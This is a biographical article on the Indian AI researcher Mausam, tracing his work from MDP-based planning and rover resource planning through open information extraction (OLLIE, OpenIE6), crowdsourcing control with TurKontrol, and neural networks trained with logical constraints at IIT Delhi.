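# Mausam: career of the computer scientist who founded IIT Delhi's School of Artificial Intelligence

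## Education and doctoral research on planning, 1997 to 2007

Mausam is an Indian computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence and publishes under a single name. He is a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi, where he led the School of Artificial Intelligence for its first three years, from September 2020 to September 2023. In AIhub's *Interview with AAAI Fellow Mausam* (2024), he describes himself as the first India-based Fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He trained in the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty when few researchers trusted neural networks. He had returned to Delhi and was starting a research group when neural networks became the dominant approach.

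Mausam studied computer science from 1997 to 2001 at IIT Delhi, one of the IITs, India's best-known public engineering universities, which admit students through a very difficult entrance examination. According to his curriculum vitae, he finished first in his department, with a grade average of 9.45 out of 10. He spent the summer of 2000 as an intern at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany. He took his first AI course as a graduate student at the University of Washington in Seattle. He told AIhub that he had gone there to work in another field and changed because AI excited him more.

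Around 2002, the best-known AI success was Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov. Neural networks had a reputation for unpredictable results that other groups struggled to reproduce, and many researchers preferred models built on explicit probabilities. Mausam's adviser for both his master's degree (2004) and doctorate (2007) was Daniel S. Weld, a University of Washington professor who had spent years on automated planning, the design of programs that work out a course of action in advance. Weld had co-written planners for continuous change (Zeno, 1994), uncertain outcomes (Buridan, 1995) and actions that take time (TGP, 1999). Mausam's thesis, "Stochastic Planning with Concurrent, Durative Actions", addressed uncertainty, time and simultaneous action together.

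### Markov decision processes

The thesis starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choosing a sequence of actions whose results are uncertain but have known probabilities. An MDP has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions, some of which are available in each state. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $\Pr(s'\mid s,a)$, at a cost $C(s,a,s')$. The process begins in a starting state and ends when it reaches any state in a set of goal states $G$. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, because a fixed list of steps may not cover the states that chance leads to.

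The best policy is the one with the least expected cost of reaching a goal. Write $J^*(s)$ for that least cost from state $s$. It is zero at a goal, and everywhere else it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$J^*(s)=\min_{a}\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,C(s,a,s')+J^*(s')\,\bigr]$$

The equation adds the immediate cost of each available action to the cost still to come, averages the total over the possible outcomes, and selects the action with the smallest average. The unknown $J^*$ appears on both sides, so programs usually start from a guess, compute the right-hand side to get a better one, and repeat until the numbers settle.

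Doing this for every state is slow, since the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe the world. Thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion states. Mausam and Weld therefore built on real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), a method from 1995. RTDP repeatedly simulates runs from the starting state, following whichever policy currently looks best, and updates only the states reached in those runs.

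### Several actions at once

An ordinary Markov decision process allows only one action at a time. In *Solving Concurrent Markov Decision Processes*, Mausam and Weld (2004) showed why this is too restrictive with the example of a Mars rover, which can warm up and calibrate an instrument while it drives.

A small calculation shows what there is to gain. Suppose a machine has two jobs to finish, each attempt takes one step, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. For a single job the Bellman equation reads $J_1 = 1 + \tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12 J_1$, so $J_1 = 2$. Two jobs one after the other take 4 steps on average. Now let the machine attempt both at once. After one step both jobs are done with probability 1/4, exactly one remains with probability 1/2, and both remain with probability 1/4:

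$$J_2 = 1 + \tfrac14\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\cdot 2 + \tfrac14 J_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tfrac34 J_2 = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad J_2 = \tfrac83$$

That is a third less time for the same work, but the planning is harder. With ten actions that are all compatible with one another, the program must choose among every non-empty subset of them at each step, which gives it $2^{10}-1 = 1{,}023$ options instead of ten. Each further action roughly doubles the count.

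Mausam and Weld's concurrent MDP treats a combination of actions as if it were one action. Two actions may run together only if neither interferes with the other's preconditions or effects, so that their order would make no difference. The cost of a combination is the sum of the resources its actions use plus the time of the longest one:

$$C(\{a_1,\dots,a_k\})=\sum_i r(a_i)+\max_i t(a_i)$$

In their later journal article, *Planning with Durative Actions in Stochastic Domains*, Mausam and Weld (2008) proved that a good combination of actions need not consist of actions that are good on their own. In their example, two switches are off and the goal is to turn both on. Each has its own action, which flips it with probability 0.9. A third action flips both with probability 0.5 and otherwise flips just one. If only one action may run at a time, the third is the best first move, with an expected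 total of about 1.56 steps. If actions may run together, running both single-switch actions is best, at about 1.21 steps, though neither is the best first move alone. A program therefore cannot solve the easy one-at-a-time problem and simply combine the actions it selects.

The program can rule out combinations of actions with little computation. The 2004 paper gives two rules for this, both of which preserve the optimal plan. "Combo-skipping" calculates a lower bound on a combination's cost from the costs of its individual actions. In a worked example, the best combination from the previous round has an expected cost of 1.69. Another candidate includes an action that would undo finished work and would cost 3 by itself. After adjusting for the saving from doing two things together, the candidate must cost at least 2.5, so the program skips it for that round without calculating its exact cost.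 "Combo-elimination" removes a combination permanently. The program solves the problem with one action at a time to get an upper bound on the optimal cost, then deletes any combination whose lower bound is higher. This test takes more computation, so the program tries combo-skipping first.

Sampling goes further but gives up the guarantee. At each state the program examines only a limited number of combinations, 40 in most experiments. It keeps the best ones from earlier rounds and draws the rest at random, favouring actions that look efficient individually, which is risky given the switch puzzle.

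Mausam and Weld tested their methods on a simulated rover, a simulated factory and an artificial family of switch puzzles. The rover problems had up to 81,000 reachable states and an average of up to 2,735 action combinations per state; the hardest switch puzzle averaged 12,287. The methods ran up to two orders of magnitude faster than existing ones, and sampling's advantage over pruning grew as more actions could run together. Across 15 problems, the worst sampled result was 0.77% above the optimal cost, and eight matched the optimum to four decimal places. When they reduced the sampled costs by a tenth and used them as the starting guess for the pruned search, they got the optimal plan every time. They had designed the test problems themselves, and they had not proved a bound on sampling's error, which they listed as future work.

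### Actions that take time

The 2004 model still gave every action the same duration. *Concurrent Probabilistic Temporal Planning* (2005), also by Mausam and Weld, allowed durations to vary, and the 2008 article developed the idea in full.

The simple approach is to start a batch of actions, wait for all of them to finish, and then choose the next batch. Mausam and Weld call these aligned epochs. Waiting for the whole batch can waste time. Suppose one action takes five minutes and another takes one minute but fails four times before it succeeds. With aligned epochs, the second attempt at the short action cannot begin until minute five, and the whole job takes nine minutes. If the program may start new actions while others are still running ("interwoven epochs"), the job takes five minutes, but each state must also record which actions are under way and for how long. In the worst case, this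 multiplies the number of states by the product of the actions' durations, so ten five-minute actions give a factor of $5^{10}$, nearly ten million.

Two devices made the interwoven search manageable. One is a better starting guess. If at most $c$ actions can run together, the best concurrent plan cannot take less than $1/c$ of the time of the best sequential plan. For the two jobs above this gives a floor of $4/2 = 2$ steps, against the true $8/3$. Dividing by the average number of simultaneous actions usually gives a closer guess, though no longer a guaranteed floor. The other device is a hybrid planner, which uses the interwoven search for states that come up often and falls back on the aligned policy for rare ones. Mausam and Weld compared the methods on timed versions of the same three families of problems:

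| Method | Average speed-up | Average time to reach the goal (optimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Interwoven search with sampling | 1 | 1.056 |
| The same, with the guaranteed floor | 1.9 | 1.031 |
| The same, with the closer guess | 2.6 | 1.028 |
| Hybrid planner | 9.7 | 1.065 |
| Aligned epochs | 131 | 1.252 |

The hybrid seems to offer the best trade-off, but its average speed-up combines about 17 on the artificial problems with only about 2 in the machine shop. Its main advantage is on the largest problems. On the largest artificial problem, which averaged 1,023 combinations per state, only the hybrid and the aligned search finished within a day. For some of the large problems, nobody had computed the true optimum, so plans were compared with the best one that any of the methods found.

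Uncertain durations make planning harder still. If five actions start together, each with five possible durations and two possible outcomes, Mausam and Weld's formula gives 872 possible next states. Their fastest planner assumed that each action would take its average time and planned again when one did not. It would expect an action equally likely to take anything from 1 to 15 minutes to take 8, then raise the estimate to 12, 14 and finally 15 if the action was still running. *Probabilistic Temporal Planning with Uncertain Durations* (2006) reported that this planner was orders of magnitude faster than the one guaranteed to find the best policy. In the 2008 tests, its plans took between 0.8% and 4.6% longer than the optimum on average, and the worst case Mausam and Weld managed to construct was 50% longer.

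A single average describes a duration poorly when it has two typical values. In one machine-shop problem, paint arrives quickly if it is in stock and slowly if someone has to order it. Under a good policy, the shop waits just long enough to find out whether the paint is in stock and, if it isn't, switches to a costlier method that needs no delivery. Mausam and Weld wrote a variant for such cases that plans with the average of each cluster of durations. It found shorter plans but took slightly more computing time.

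In the article, Mausam and Weld also proved that a common shortcut in planning without uncertainty can miss the only solution. Many planners try starting an action only at moments when something else might change, such as the end of another action. For example, a four-minute action might need the power on throughout and a door open at the end, while a two-minute action opens the door when it starts and cuts the power when it ends. The second action has to begin between minutes two and four, when nothing else changes. Existing planners such as SAPA and Prottle could wrongly report that problems of this kind had no solution. Mausam and Weld's own algorithms could make the same error, so the two researchers kept to a simpler type of action, for which they proved the shortcut safe.

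### NASA Ames and continuous resources

Mausam worked on the rover problem as an intern at NASA's Ames Research Center in California from October to December 2004. NASA also helped fund his doctoral research. The agency had a practical interest in the problem because rovers of the time received a simple plan for a single goal, and if it failed they stopped and waited for new instructions. *An AO\* Algorithm for Planning with Continuous Resources*, a workshop paper Mausam wrote with Benazera, Brafman and others, cites an estimate that the 1997 Mars Pathfinder rover spent between 40% and 75% of its time doing nothing because plans had not gone as expected.

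The work at Ames dropped simultaneous actions and took up a different difficulty. Time and battery charge vary continuously, a rover cannot know beforehand how much of either a drive will use, and scientists ask for more observations than it can make. A state here has two parts: a discrete part $n$, which includes the goals already achieved, and the remaining resources $x$. The aim is to collect the greatest expected reward before the resources run out, so the Bellman equation takes a maximum, and an integral covers the uncertain consumption:

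$$V_n(x)=\max_{a}\sum_{n'}\Pr(n'\mid n,x,a)\int \Pr(x'\mid n,x,a,n')\,\bigl[R_{n'}(x')+V_{n'}(x')\bigr]\,dx'$$

The group's algorithm, HAO\*, searches forward from the rover's starting point. It groups states that have the same discrete part and stores for each group a function of the remaining time and energy, where the older AO\* method stored one number. The best action can then depend on the battery, so the rover might drive to a distant rock if it has plenty of charge and photograph a near one if it does not. Twenty goals allow more than a million combinations of done and not done, but a rover with limited power can reach only a small share of them, and the search skips the rest. In the journal version, *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains*, Meuleau, Benazera and colleagues (2009) report that the method works well on rover problems.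 It assumes that resources only run down, which excludes a battery that recharges from sunlight.

Mausam was the first author of the main conference paper, *Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains* (2005), and had four co-authors, including researchers at Ames. Even so, he later described his doctoral work as mostly theoretical. He told Jayadevan (2019), for *India has problems that the West does not have*, that he had always hoped to see MDPs in practical use. He later found that use in crowdsourcing, which means paying many people online to do small tasks.

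Mausam completed his doctoral thesis in August 2007. According to his homepage, it received an honourable mention for the best dissertation award of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS) in September 2008.

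## Research faculty at the University of Washington, 2007 to 2013

Mausam stayed at the University of Washington, where he had been a student. His curriculum vitae lists two months as a postdoctoral researcher, August and September 2007, and he calls one of the university's professors his post-PhD mentor. From October 2007 to September 2013 he was a research assistant professor at the university's Turing Center, a new centre for work on machine learning and language. This was a faculty post without tenure. He supervised doctoral students, taught graduate courses and led research grants, including one of about $450,000 from the US National Science Foundation for work on planning under uncertainty.

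Mausam had expected to go into industry and told AIhub that he already had a few good offers. But he also wanted to teach in India eventually, and his mentors advised him to take a faculty job first. Oren Etzioni, a Washington professor who had just won the funding for the Turing Center, offered him one. Mausam had no background in language research, but he recalled to Jayadevan that someone at the centre told him they would rather have a good researcher from another area than a weaker one from their own. It took him a couple of years to get used to being a professor among people who had known him as a student.

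He learned language processing while working with Etzioni and continued to work on planning with Weld. His early language projects drew on the probabilistic methods he already knew. One, published in 2009 with Etzioni, Weld and others, used probabilistic inference to compile a very large multilingual dictionary.

### Open information extraction

Etzioni was already working on open information extraction (Open IE), and Mausam soon joined him. In traditional information extraction, researchers decide beforehand which relations they want, such as "is the capital of", and build an extractor for each. That is little help to someone who does not yet know what a collection of documents contains. An Open IE program takes the relation from the words of the sentence itself, so it needs no list. The University of Washington's *Open IE* project page gives this example:

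> U.S. president Barack Obama gave his inaugural address on January 20, 2013.

The program extracts two facts from the sentence. One is (Barack Obama; is president of; U.S.). The other uses the relation "gave" to connect Obama with the speech and its date.

A search engine can then use such facts to answer a question directly. The first fact is harder to extract because no verb in the sentence expresses it.

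ReVerb, Washington's 2011 extractor, could not find facts of that kind because it looked only for relation phrases that began with a verb and stood between the two things they connected. It also ignored context, so if a sentence said that early astronomers believed the earth was the centre of the universe, it would extract their belief as a fact.

In *Open Language Learning for Information Extraction*, Mausam, Schmitz and colleagues (2012) presented OLLIE, a successor to ReVerb that learned from the earlier system's output. They reasoned that almost any relation expressed in an unusual way also appears somewhere on the web in the plain form that ReVerb could handle, so the plain examples could be used to find the unusual ones.

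Training began with more than 110,000 facts that ReVerb had extracted from web pages with high confidence. Each had to occur at least twice and connect proper names, as in (Paul Annacone; is the coach of; Federer). For every fact, the program collected all the web sentences that contained its main words in some form, which gave 18 million sentences in total. One might begin "Now coached by Annacone, Federer is winning", which expresses the same fact in a different order.

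Many of these sentences contained the right words by accident. One described a man born in Donegal, in the north-west of Ireland, where "the Boyles did their schooling", so it matched the fact that Boyle was born in Ireland. To remove these accidental matches, the program analysed the grammar of each sentence and kept it only if short grammatical links connected the words of the fact. About 4 million pairs of fact and sentence remained. In a random sample of 100 pairs, the sentence expressed the fact in 90, compared with 64 without the filter.

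The program then turned each pair into a pattern, which consisted of the grammatical path connecting the two names and the relation word, and a template for writing out the fact. Some patterns were general enough to use with any relation. For example, "Michael Webb appeared on Oprah" and "Alexander the Great advanced to Babylon" both follow the pattern of a subject, a past-tense verb, a preposition and a second name.

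Other patterns work only with certain words. "Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates" means that Gates is a co-founder of Microsoft, but the same pattern applied to "Chicago Symphony Orchestra" would wrongly imply that the orchestra is the symphony of Chicago. For these patterns, OLLIE kept a list of the words found in the position of "co-founder". If more than three quarters of the list were words for people, it accepted any word for a person, and it did the same for places.

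OLLIE handled context by adding fields to a fact. One field attributed the claim about the earth to the early astronomers. Another held conditions, such as "if he wins five key states" for the prediction that Romney would be elected President. If neither field applied but the wording still looked doubtful, the program gave the fact a lower confidence score.

Mausam and colleagues tested OLLIE on 300 random sentences from news, Wikipedia and a biology textbook, and two people judged the results. At a precision of about 0.75 (three in four extracted facts correct), OLLIE found 4.4 times as many correct facts as ReVerb. Users can choose to get fewer facts with more certainty, or the reverse. Across that whole range, measured by the area under the curve of precision against the number of correct facts, OLLIE scored 2.7 times as high as ReVerb and 1.9 times as high as WOE-parse, an extractor by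 Fei Wu and Weld, Mausam's former adviser.

OLLIE's gains over ReVerb were far larger for relations usually expressed with nouns. In 100 million web sentences, OLLIE found an estimated 8,566 correct instances of "is capital of", compared with 146 for ReVerb. Mausam and colleagues had picked four such relations to show the effect and called the result a best case. In the ordinary test set, most of OLLIE's facts still depended on verbs.

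To measure how much OLLIE missed, they also marked every related pair of noun phrases in 50 sentences by hand. OLLIE found 47% of the pairs. A Lund University program that labels the roles of words around each verb or noun found 54%, and the two together found 67%. Mistakes in the grammatical analysis OLLIE relied on caused 32% of its wrong extractions, more than any other cause.

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave Mausam and colleagues its ten-year test-of-time award for the OLLIE paper.

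### From version 4 to version 6

OLLIE could extract only facts that connected two things, and this limit caused another 12% of its errors. Version 4, the last that the Washington group developed, removed this limit. According to *OpenIE standalone*, the software page for version 5.1, version 4 also replaced OLLIE's learned patterns with semantic role labelling, the method used by the Lund program. Etzioni was turning to other work when Mausam moved to IIT Delhi in 2013, so Mausam took the project with him.

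Version 5 came out of a master's thesis that Swarnadeep Saha wrote under Mausam's supervision in Delhi. It improved the extraction of noun relations, facts with numbers, and facts from sentences with "and" or "or". The program splits a sentence with "and" or "or" into simpler ones, then extracts facts from each.

Version 6 replaced the hand-built stages with a neural network. The most accurate extractor at the time, also from Mausam's group, generated each fact word by word and processed all the earlier facts again before starting the next one. This avoided repetition but limited it to about three sentences a second. Faster programs labelled the words of the sentence instead and handled about 150 sentences a second, but they predicted each fact without regard to the others and were less accurate.

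*OpenIE6* (Kolluru, Adlakha and colleagues, 2020) combined the two approaches. The program fills in a grid with one column for each word and one row for each fact, marking every word as subject, relation, object or none of these. It fills in one row at a time and passes the labels of each finished row to the next, so it can take earlier facts into account without rereading them. Three extra columns, for "is", "of" and "from", supply words that a fact may need but the sentence lacks.

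The first version of the grid tended to leave things out. Kolluru and colleagues therefore added penalties during training, including one for every important word that no fact covers:

$$J=\sum_n x_n\Bigl(1-\max_{m}\,\max_{k\in\{S,R,O\}}Y_{mn}(k)\Bigr)$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if word $n$ is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb and 0 otherwise, and $Y_{mn}(k)$ is the probability that the network assigns to label $k$ for that word in row $m$. If the network never gives a noun more than a 0.3 chance of belonging to any fact, the noun adds 0.7 to the penalty. In a medical sentence listing the signs of a displaced lens, the program without the penalty dropped the last sign, a change in the depth of the eye's front chamber. The program with the penalty kept it, and a further component split the list into four separate facts.

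The finished system was ten times faster than the group's previous one. On three of four scoring methods, it gained at least 4 points in F1, a measure that combines the share of extracted facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that are found. The component for splitting lists beat the best published result by 12.3 points. Most of that gain came from using BERT, a language model from Google, since the component was only 1.8 points ahead of a simpler program that also used BERT.

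Mausam told AIhub that Google holds a licence for the Open IE software and that several other companies have used it. He told Jayadevan that the group's efforts were part of the reason Google moved from listing documents to answering questions directly. To support this, he said that several of the researchers had gone to Google to argue for Open IE. That makes some influence plausible, but it doesn't establish how much.

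Large language models (LLMs) have since changed how people extract facts from text, because users can describe the facts they want in ordinary language. Mausam's group now uses them for extraction. His curriculum vitae lists LLaMat, a 2024 project on LLMs that extract information from materials science papers, and a 2025 undergraduate thesis on relation extraction with LLMs. Both look for particular kinds of facts, whereas Open IE was meant to collect whatever facts a text contained. A small dedicated program is probably still cheaper than an LLM for doing that across hundreds of millions of sentences.

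### Crowdsourcing and TurKontrol

While he was learning about language, Mausam also began to apply Markov decision processes (MDPs) to crowdsourcing. He and Weld were supervising students together when platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk became popular. Workers there earn a few cents a task, and their reliability varies. Someone who needs a trustworthy answer can ask several workers the same question, but each answer costs money.

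In *Decision-Theoretic Control of Crowd-Sourced Workflows* (2010), Dai, Mausam and Weld treated the control of crowdsourced workflows as a planning problem and tested a program for it, TurKontrol, in simulation. A year later, in *Artificial Intelligence for Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, they estimated the program's parameters from real workers and ran it on live tasks. The title plays on a popular description of crowdsourcing as "artificial artificial intelligence". *POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest account.

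TurKontrol uses a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision-maker cannot see the true state. For a yes-or-no question, the hidden state is the correct answer and the question's difficulty. The program assigns a probability to every possible state and updates these probabilities, called its belief, after each reply. At each step it can buy another reply, submit "yes" or submit "no". It buys replies only for the information, since they do not change the correct answer.

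A small example shows why the program has to look more than one step ahead. Suppose that workers are right 80% of the time, that "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start, and that the first worker says yes. The probability of "yes" is now

$$\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.5}=0.8,$$

so submitting "yes" at once carries a 0.20 risk of error. Now consider buying one more reply. The second worker agrees with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, and both are wrong with probability $0.2^2=0.04$. With probability 0.32 they disagree, which leaves the program with a coin toss. The expected error is

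$$0.04+0.32\times0.5=0.20,$$

exactly what it was before. A program that looks only one reply ahead sees no benefit and stops.

Suppose instead that it plans to ask a third worker if the second disagrees. The third reply then settles the matter and is wrong 20% of the time:

$$0.04+0.32\times0.2=0.104$$

This plan nearly halves the error and needs 1.32 extra replies on average. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, the plan lowers the expected penalty from errors by 0.096, so it is worthwhile whenever the penalty for each extra reply is less than $0.096/1.32\approx0.073$.

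The example leaves out difficulty. In the model of Dai and colleagues, a worker's chance of being right is

$$a=\tfrac12\bigl(1+(1-d)^{\gamma}\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the difficulty of the question, from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ is larger for workers who make more mistakes. On the hardest questions, everyone is guessing. Suppose that $\gamma=1$ and that a question is equally likely to be easy ($d=0.1$, workers right 95% of the time) or hard ($d=0.7$, right 65% of the time). The average is still 80%. But if the first two workers disagree, the probability that the question is hard rises from 50% to 83%, and the third worker's expected accuracy falls to 70%. The same plan now leaves an error of about 0.145 and pays only if a reply costs less than about 0.044.

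In simulations of a more complicated task, Dai and colleagues found that looking two steps ahead always gave better results than looking one step ahead. Three and four steps gave nearly identical results, and each extra step took about ten times as much computation.

That task was to describe a picture. One worker writes a description, another tries to improve it, and others vote on which version is better, for as many rounds as seem worthwhile. TurKontrol decides when to ask for votes, how many to buy and when to stop. Dai and colleagues compared it with TurKit, an earlier toolkit that always collected two votes in each round, and a third if the first two disagreed. They ran both systems on Mechanical Turk with the same 40 pictures and at about the same cost, roughly 46 cents a picture. In all, 655 workers took part.

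Other workers then scored the results on a scale from 0 to 1. TurKontrol's descriptions averaged 0.67 and TurKit's 0.60. Each improvement is harder to get than the one before, and reaching TurKontrol's average with TurKit cost 28.7% more.

TurKontrol and TurKit differed mainly in how they used votes. TurKontrol bought none in the first two rounds, when almost any change is an improvement, and bought more later, when a new version could easily be worse. One picture showed Gene Hackman in the film *The Conversation*, crouching in a hotel bathroom over a hidden tape recorder. In the sixth round, TurKontrol collected six votes, all in agreement, and ended with an accurate description of the scene. TurKit relied on three votes in that round and ended with a description of a man wondering how to repair a toilet.

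Lin, Mausam and Weld extended the idea to tasks that a requester can present in more than one way. Their program, AgentHunt, switches to another version of the question if the first seems to confuse people. On 106 tasks in which workers classified a name in a text, AgentHunt was right about 92% of the time, against 86% for TurKontrol. AgentHunt had spent more, so Dai and colleagues also ran TurKontrol with a higher penalty for mistakes, which raised its spending slightly above AgentHunt's. TurKontrol was then 85% accurate, so AgentHunt made about half as many errors at a similar cost.

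These programs assume that workers answer honestly and do not collude. They also require the customer to put a price on quality or on a wrong answer, and Dai and colleagues acknowledged that most people would find this difficult. In 2019 Mausam told Jayadevan that his group had not formally transferred the technology to any company, and that the work had instead influenced other researchers.

### The MDP book and the doctoral students

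Mausam also continued to study MDPs for their own sake, mainly with Weld and the doctoral student Andrey Kolobov. One of their subjects was dead ends, states from which no goal can be reached, such as when a rover has tipped over. The expected cost of reaching the goal from a dead end is infinite. If every policy risks ending up in one, every policy has an infinite expected cost, and the Bellman equation can no longer be used to distinguish a careful policy from a reckless one. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld published a theory of such problems in 2012. In 2011, they and Peng Dai had entered a planner called Glutton in the International Probabilistic Planning Competition and were runners-up in the MDP track.

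In 2012 Mausam and Kolobov published a book, *Planning with Markov Decision Processes: An AI Perspective*. They taught the subject together that summer at a planning school in São Paulo and at the AAAI conference in Toronto.

Kolobov was one of seven doctoral students whom Mausam advised or co-advised during his Washington years:

| Student | Finished | Dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| Peng Dai | 2011 | Decision Making under Uncertainty: Scalability and Applications |
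| Thomas Lin | 2012 | Leveraging Knowledge Bases in Web Text Processing |
| Andrey Kolobov | 2013 | Scalable Methods and Expressive Models for Planning under Uncertainty |
| Alan Ritter | 2013 | Extracting Knowledge from Twitter and the Web |
| Janara Christensen | 2014 | Towards Large Scale Summarization |
| Christopher Lin | 2017 | The Intelligent Management of Crowd-Powered Machine Learning |
| Jonathan Bragg | 2018 | Self-Improving Crowdsourcing: Near-Effortless Design of Adaptive Distributed Work |

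Dai and Kolobov each received an honourable mention for the ICAPS dissertation award, as Mausam had in 2008. Dai had joined Google by the time the long TurKontrol article appeared in 2013. Bragg began working with Mausam in April 2013, six months before Mausam moved to Delhi. Their first paper together, written with Weld, was about using crowds to sort items into categories. It won the best paper award at that year's conference on human computation and crowdsourcing. Mausam continued to co-advise Bragg and Christopher Lin from India until they finished.

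## Return to IIT Delhi and the founding of the School of AI, 2013 to 2023

In October 2013, twelve years after graduating from IIT Delhi, Mausam returned there to teach, as he had long planned. His curriculum vitae lists the first ten months as a visiting position. He became an associate professor in 2014 and a full professor in 2019, and he kept an affiliate post at the University of Washington.

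He had worked on planning, language and crowdsourcing, an unusually wide range for a young professor, and described himself to Jayadevan as "broad and also shallow". In Delhi he gradually concentrated on what he calls intelligent information systems, programs that read text, store the facts they find and use them to answer questions or hold a conversation. This work included Open IE and chatbots. A florist's chatbot, for example, has to understand a request for chrysanthemums, check the stock and work out whether the flowers can arrive in time. Mausam wanted to build such programs for new businesses without first paying people to annotate many conversations. He also advised several startups, including one that analysed tweets and one that sold medicines.

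He was building this group just as the field changed its methods. In 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and over the next few years neural networks became the dominant method in language processing too. Mausam had trained in methods that start from known probabilities. A neural network instead learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answers, and it may need a hundred thousand or more, so a researcher's budget for data began to matter a great deal.

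### Research in India

Mausam told Jayadevan in February 2019 that Stanford could spend $100,000 on a dataset that the whole world then used, and collect thousands of citations for it. His own group might have $1,000 for a new task, enough for about 10,000 labels. Computing power was less of a problem, and he thought Indian language researchers were good at sharing the data they had.

He was more concerned about people. India had a huge number of students, but the best graduates of the IITs usually left for the world's top ten or so universities, and only a small fraction of AI researchers worked in India. He added that universities of similar rank elsewhere had the same problem.

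Research money was available, but professors had to apply to many sources that each gave a little. They also had to manage budgets and purchasing, which administrators would do in the West. This work took time away from research.

Mausam thought India's advantage was that it had problems Western researchers did not, such as processing Indian languages. He also saw the shortage of data as an opportunity, because it forced researchers to find methods that needed less.

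### Neural networks that obey rules

One such method came from Mausam's work with Parag Singla, a colleague in the computer science department. If there are too few examples to learn from, a person who understands the task can supply some of the missing knowledge as rules. Methods that combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic are called neuro-symbolic. The 2019 paper *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints* described a way to train a network on examples and rules together. Mausam and Singla, the senior members of the team, wrote it with Nandwani and Pathak.

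Suppose a network labels each word in a sentence by its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and by whether it belongs to the name of a person, place or organisation. A linguist knows that a word in an organisation's name should be a noun or a preposition. The network would learn this from enough examples, but if trained on only a few hundred sentences, it may label the same word as both a verb and part of an organisation's name.

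A rule like this is either true or false, whereas a network produces probabilities and learns by making small adjustments to them. Nandwani and colleagues therefore translated the rules into arithmetic. "Not A" becomes one minus the probability of A, and "A or B" becomes the sum of the two probabilities, up to a maximum of 1. The rule about organisations is equivalent to "not an organisation, or a noun, or a preposition", so the amount by which the network breaks it is

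$$v=\max\bigl(0,\;P(\text{organisation})-P(\text{noun})-P(\text{preposition})\bigr).$$

If the network gives a word a 0.7 probability of being part of an organisation's name, and probabilities of 0.4 for noun, 0.1 for preposition and 0.5 for verb, the violation is $0.7-0.4-0.1=0.2$. The network can remove the violation by lowering the organisation probability or raising the noun probability.

The next problem is how much weight to give each rule compared with the labelled examples. If the weight is too small, the network ignores the rule, and if it is too large, the network may satisfy the rule at the expense of correct answers. Earlier methods often left this choice to the researcher. Nandwani and colleagues used Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for minimising one quantity while keeping others fixed, to set the weights during training. The network tries to minimise

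$$\mathcal{L}(w,\lambda)=L(w)+\sum_k \lambda_k h_k(w),$$

where $w$ stands for the network's internal settings, $L(w)$ is its average error on the labelled examples, $h_k(w)$ is the total violation of rule $k$ over all the examples, and $\lambda_k$ is the weight of that rule.

Each rule's weight starts at zero, so the network first learns from the examples alone. The program then increases each weight in proportion to the remaining violation, $\lambda_k\leftarrow\lambda_k+\alpha h_k(w)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. It adjusts the network to the new weights and repeats the process. A rule's weight grows only while the network violates that rule, so the penalty rises for rules it keeps breaking. Each round has more adjustment steps than the last, and Nandwani and colleagues proved that under this schedule the process eventually settles at a local solution.

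Adding up the violations also keeps the number of weights manageable. With 20 rules and 1,000 sentences, the method needs 20 weights, one per rule, instead of the 20,000 it would need with a separate weight for every rule in every sentence.

The rule term does not depend on the correct answers. Labelling a word as both "organisation" and "verb" is wrong whatever the word really is. The network can therefore learn to follow the rules using unlabelled text, which costs almost nothing to collect.

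The translation into arithmetic is not exact, however. Suppose "organisation" is the most likely name label, with probability 0.45, while the part-of-speech probabilities are 0.55 for verb, 0.25 for noun and 0.20 for preposition. The violation is zero, because $0.25+0.20=0.45$. But the program outputs the most likely label of each kind, "organisation" and "verb", and this pair breaks the rule.

Nandwani and colleagues tested the method on three language tasks. The first was semantic role labelling, the method behind version 4 of Open IE. One set of rules required the labelled phrases to match the sentence's grammatical structure, and another excluded impossible sequences of labels. The usual alternative is to train without rules and correct the output afterwards, so they tried that as well, using only the rules about sequences. The table gives F1 scores for networks trained on small random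 parts of a standard collection, and the number of violations for the smallest part:

| Method | 1% of data | 5% of data | 10% of data | Violations at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.99 | 72.64 | 76.04 | 14,857 |
| Training with rules | 66.21 | 74.27 | 77.19 | 9,406 |
| Ordinary training, output corrected | 67.90 | 75.96 | 78.63 | 5,737 |
| Training with rules, output corrected | 68.71 | 76.51 | 78.72 | 5,039 |

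Training with rules helped most when data was scarcest, but correcting the output helped more. After that correction, training with rules added only 0.8 points with 1% of the data and 0.1 points with 10%.

The method did better on the second task, labelling names and parts of speech together. Nandwani and colleagues used between 400 and about 37,000 training sentences and averaged the results over ten random samples of each size. Training with rules improved the F1 score, mainly for the smaller samples, and adding unlabelled sentences improved it further. Almost no violations remained, so correcting the output brought no extra benefit, and it made the program 3 to 15 times slower to use. Correcting the output until it obeyed every rule made it less accurate than the ordinary network's output.

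The largest gains came on the third task, assigning people, places and things to more than 1,000 types arranged in a hierarchy. There were 1,891 rules requiring certain related types to appear together, and about 555,000 ruling out pairs such as "library" and "camera". The score was mean average precision, which is high when a program ranks the right types above the wrong ones. With 5% of the training data, the score rose from 68.6 to 80.1, and rule violations fell from 22,715 to 25. The ordinary network reached only 70.5 with all the data. The comparison was fair, because Nandwani and colleagues had trained the ordinary network for longer than its designers had and got better results than the designers originally published.

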